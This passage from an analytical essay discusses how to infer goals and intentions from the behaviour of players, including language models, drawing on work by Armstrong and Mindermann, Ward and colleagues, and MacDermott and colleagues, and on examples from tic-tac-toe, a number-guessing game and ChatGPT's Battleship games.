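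The theorem covers players who always make the same choice in the same situation, but move probabilities are ambiguous in the same way. In the position above, suppose a player scores the outcome it wants as +1 and the opposite as −1, and weights each move by exp(1.10 × score). Its preferred move then has about nine times the weight of the other. A player that wants the opposite outcome but favours its worst move uses −1.10 instead, which gives the same probabilities.

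| Goal | Decision procedure | Square 4 | Square 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose | favours the move with the higher score | 90% | 10% |
| Win | favours the move with the lower score | 90% | 10% |
| Put a mark on square 4 | favours the move with the higher score | 90% | 10% |
| None | always uses these two probabilities | 90% | 10% |

Simplicity gives little reason to reject the explanation that a player wants to win and favours its worst moves, even though it sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the goal and the procedure. Adding two minus signs turns the first row of the table into the second, so the two programs are almost equally long. The explanation with no goal is also close to the shortest possible, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour.

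Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the natural explanation is extremely short. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term that Armstrong and Mindermann leave partly to intuition. They also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the empty ones because it has to record the details of human biases. This argument matters less in tic-tac-toe, where the goal of winning and a complete search both take only a few lines of code, but negating both the goal and the search still produces the same moves.

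In an online discussion of the paper, participants objected that the same argument would apply to physics, because many combinations of natural laws and starting conditions fit any sequence of events. If they are right, inferring a goal from behaviour needs extra assumptions, as most other inference does.

### Making the outcome certain

One reply to this problem is to change the incentives and see whether the choice changes. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, built a definition of intention on this idea. A player intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome after another action would make that action just as good. For a player that chose action a over action b, the condition for outcome o is

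U(a) ≤ U(b, with o guaranteed),

where U is how good the player expects the result to be.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. In chess, the same test would distinguish a checkmate from a pawn that the winner happened to lose along the way. The full definition also covers actions that several outcomes justify only in combination.

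An observer cannot read U directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version: fix the outcome and see whether the player acts differently. In the tic-tac-toe position, the experimenter could add a rule that taking square 9 counts as a loss for O. Both moves then lose, and a player that wanted to lose has no reason to prefer 4. A comparison rule, that taking 9 counts as a win for O, only states what is already true. The experimenter could also delete the remark about the child. The table shows the probability of square 4 under each explanation:

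| Explanation | Original prompt | 9 counts as a loss | 9 counts as a win | Remark deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Copied habit | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Role | 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Wish to lose | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The player that made an error already rated 9 as a loss, so it changes its move only when reminded that 9 wins. The two players that aim for X to win stop preferring either move when both lose. By the definition, both of these players intended the loss, even though one got that aim from the prompt.

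The four explanations now predict different results, but the player that wants to win and favours the moves it rates worst would match the last row in every column. To rule it out, we need an assumption that we cannot get from its choices, such as that players do not systematically favour the moves they rate worst. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and suggest that people can agree about one another's goals because they share these assumptions. It is less obvious which assumptions suit a language model, because its training text includes games by strong players, beginners and people who lost on purpose.

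Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help. They also told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

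A third conversation exposed a weakness of the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise that the instructions were for making explosives, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and a new rule in a game prompt could also have such side effects.

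### Looking at how the player decides

Evidence about intent can also come from outside the choices. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat it, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting as if he had a very strong hand. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will.

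If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she was playing for money or for love. The version playing for money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The version playing for love would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Showing Alice that Bob has a weak hand would also help, because she would then call if she was playing for money and fold if she was playing for love. However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observers who infer her motive from this response are already relying on assumptions about how people behave.

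Reading the code works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" stands for that. A language model's activations have no such labels. In the tic-tac-toe position, researchers might find activations that are strong when X is about to win and that make square 4 more likely. They would still have to show that these activations represent X's victory and not, say, a threat to block.

### Treating a goal as a prediction

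Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict many of its moves without knowing its code. On this view, "it wants to lose" and "it wants to win but favours its worst moves" may not be competing descriptions of a player, since they always lead to the same predictions. We would then not need to look for a hidden fact that decides between them.

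MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better a goal predicts a player's choices than random choice does. The goal enters through the familiar exponential formula, in which a parameter β says how strongly the player pursues it. For a series of decisions, the score is

G = max over β of Σ E[ log p_β(move) − log(1/n) ],

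where p_β is the predicted probability, n is the number of available moves, and E averages over the player's actual choices. The score is 0 for random choice and at most log n per decision. Their example is a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time when it can go left or right. It scores 0.19 towards the goal of getting the cheese, out of a maximum of 0.69.

In the tic-tac-toe position, the model scores 0.37 towards both losing and winning. The scores are equal because β can be negative, so playing consistently against a goal counts as much as playing for it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a sign would distinguish the two. The model's score towards winning would then be −0.37, but it would be the same whether the model's play came from an error, a habit, a role or a wish to lose.

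The measure becomes more useful over many positions, because a single β has to fit them all. Suppose the model gives the losing move 90% in one position and the winning move 90% in another with the same stakes. The best-fitting β is then 0, and so is the score towards winning, although the model strongly prefers one move in each position. A habit of blocking could produce this pattern if blocking loses in one position and wins in the other.

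To use the measure in a game, researchers would have to know how the opponent replies and choose an outcome to measure, such as the game's result. They should not choose the move itself, because any player that always makes the same choices gets the maximum score for the goal of making them. MacDermott and colleagues add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative for the same reason. The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. In a small grid world, a perfect player's score fell as they enlarged the target from one square to four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Similarly, winning from a position in which almost every move wins is weak evidence that a model was trying to win.

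Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such scores describe how well an observer's model fits a system, not an objective property of it. They ask how one could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning by a certain margin. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The same problem arises in a game when every legal move loses. They also point out that the measure treats everything except the player as a fixed environment. When two players respond to each other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

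Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a game. The rules define a short list of possible results, and a program with fixed settings can serve as the opponent, though the score then applies only to play against that program. Researchers still choose which goals to compare, but this does not make all attributions equally good, because the explanations in the rule-change table predict different moves.

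### "I have chosen a number"

Models also describe their own aims and decisions, but these descriptions may not be reliable evidence of intent. In Parfenova's chess experiments, explanations raised the ranking of the move they named but did not favour the correct one. In a guessing game, a model may report a decision it has not yet made, which is a more basic reason for doubt.

In an online forum debate about whether ChatGPT plans the stories it tells, one participant proposed asking it to think of a number between 1 and 100, reply only "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about the number. The participant believed that the model would not have chosen a number when it replied "Ready" but would settle on one while answering, and that different questions could lead it to different numbers. Others on this side argued that the model has nowhere to store a hidden choice, because it computes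 each token from the text so far and would have to work out any plan again from that text every time.

The opposing side replied that a model can have a general direction without having fixed the details. A jazz soloist may not know the next notes but knows when the solo has to end, and ChatGPT's stories usually reach a proper ending too. The activations computed for earlier text also remain available and influence what follows. Two of the participants eventually agreed that they expected the same computations and disagreed only about whether to call the result a plan. The sceptic accepted that the number would be determined from the start if the model also wrote the questions and ran at temperature zero. But the model would not necessarily have computed the number by then.

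An experimenter could use output probabilities to test part of this by copying the conversation after "Ready" and asking "Is it above 50?" in 150 copies at temperature 1. If 90 answers were yes and 60 were no, the model could not have been answering truthfully about one fixed number. A sample of that size should be enough for a rough estimate, because estimated success rates stabilised after about 150 runs in the experiments of *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025). That paper tests whether models can hold on to a concept they have not written down, and links failures to self-contradiction.

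Consistent answers would be harder to interpret. If every copy led to 42, the model might have stored 42 at "Ready", or it might tend to answer 42 whenever someone asks for a number. It could not have stored 42 in one conversation and 17 in another, because the identical text up to "Ready" would produce the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. By contrast, a model that reasons in hidden text can write a number there, which fixes the choice for as long as the software keeps that text available.

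*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) quotes a model's reasoning about a secret word it claimed to have. The model described the word as built up during the dialogue, not stored. This description fits the sceptics' view but is weak evidence for it, because a model could repeat such a description from its training text whether or not it was true.

### Announced strategies in Battleship

In Hornbeck's Battleship games of August 2025, we can compare what ChatGPT announced with where it fired. In the first game, on a 5×5 board with two ships, its shots mostly matched its announcements. After a hit at B3, ChatGPT said it was looking for the ship's orientation and fired at the neighbouring squares A3 and C3. It won in seven shots without repeating any, although it claimed at one point to have sunk a ship that was still afloat.

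The rematch was played on a 56-square board against a different version of ChatGPT, and it went worse. According to *A Little Analysis Goes*, ChatGPT said at its tenth shot that it would sweep one section methodically. The eleventh shot landed four squares away and the twelfth in the opposite quarter of the board. Later it said it would move horizontally but moved vertically, to a square it had already tried.

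Two other announcements matched the shots that followed more closely. After 19 misses, ChatGPT vowed to hit a ship within five shots, and the fourth one hit. But seven of the 37 untried squares held ships, so five random shots at those 37 squares would have hit at least one ship about 67% of the time. The row-by-row sweep that Hornbeck had prompted is better evidence, because the announcement predicted particular squares. ChatGPT did move along the top row and skipped A4, which it had already tried, but it also fired twice more at A7, where it had already missed. By Dennett's standard, it was useful for a while to describe ChatGPT as sweeping the row, but not as searching methodically.

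The repeated shots add little evidence of intent. In 95% of Hornbeck's simulated random games, between 8 and 16 shots were repeats, but the post gives no total for ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell whether it fell outside that range. Avoiding repeats would suggest that ChatGPT remembered its earlier shots, not that it had an aim. The post is also one player's account of two games, and it includes no probabilities. With an open-weight model, an experimenter could measure the probability of the next square in the row with and without the announcement of the sweep in the text. A much lower probability without the announcement would show that it had influenced the shot, though the model might only have been keeping its moves consistent with what it had written.
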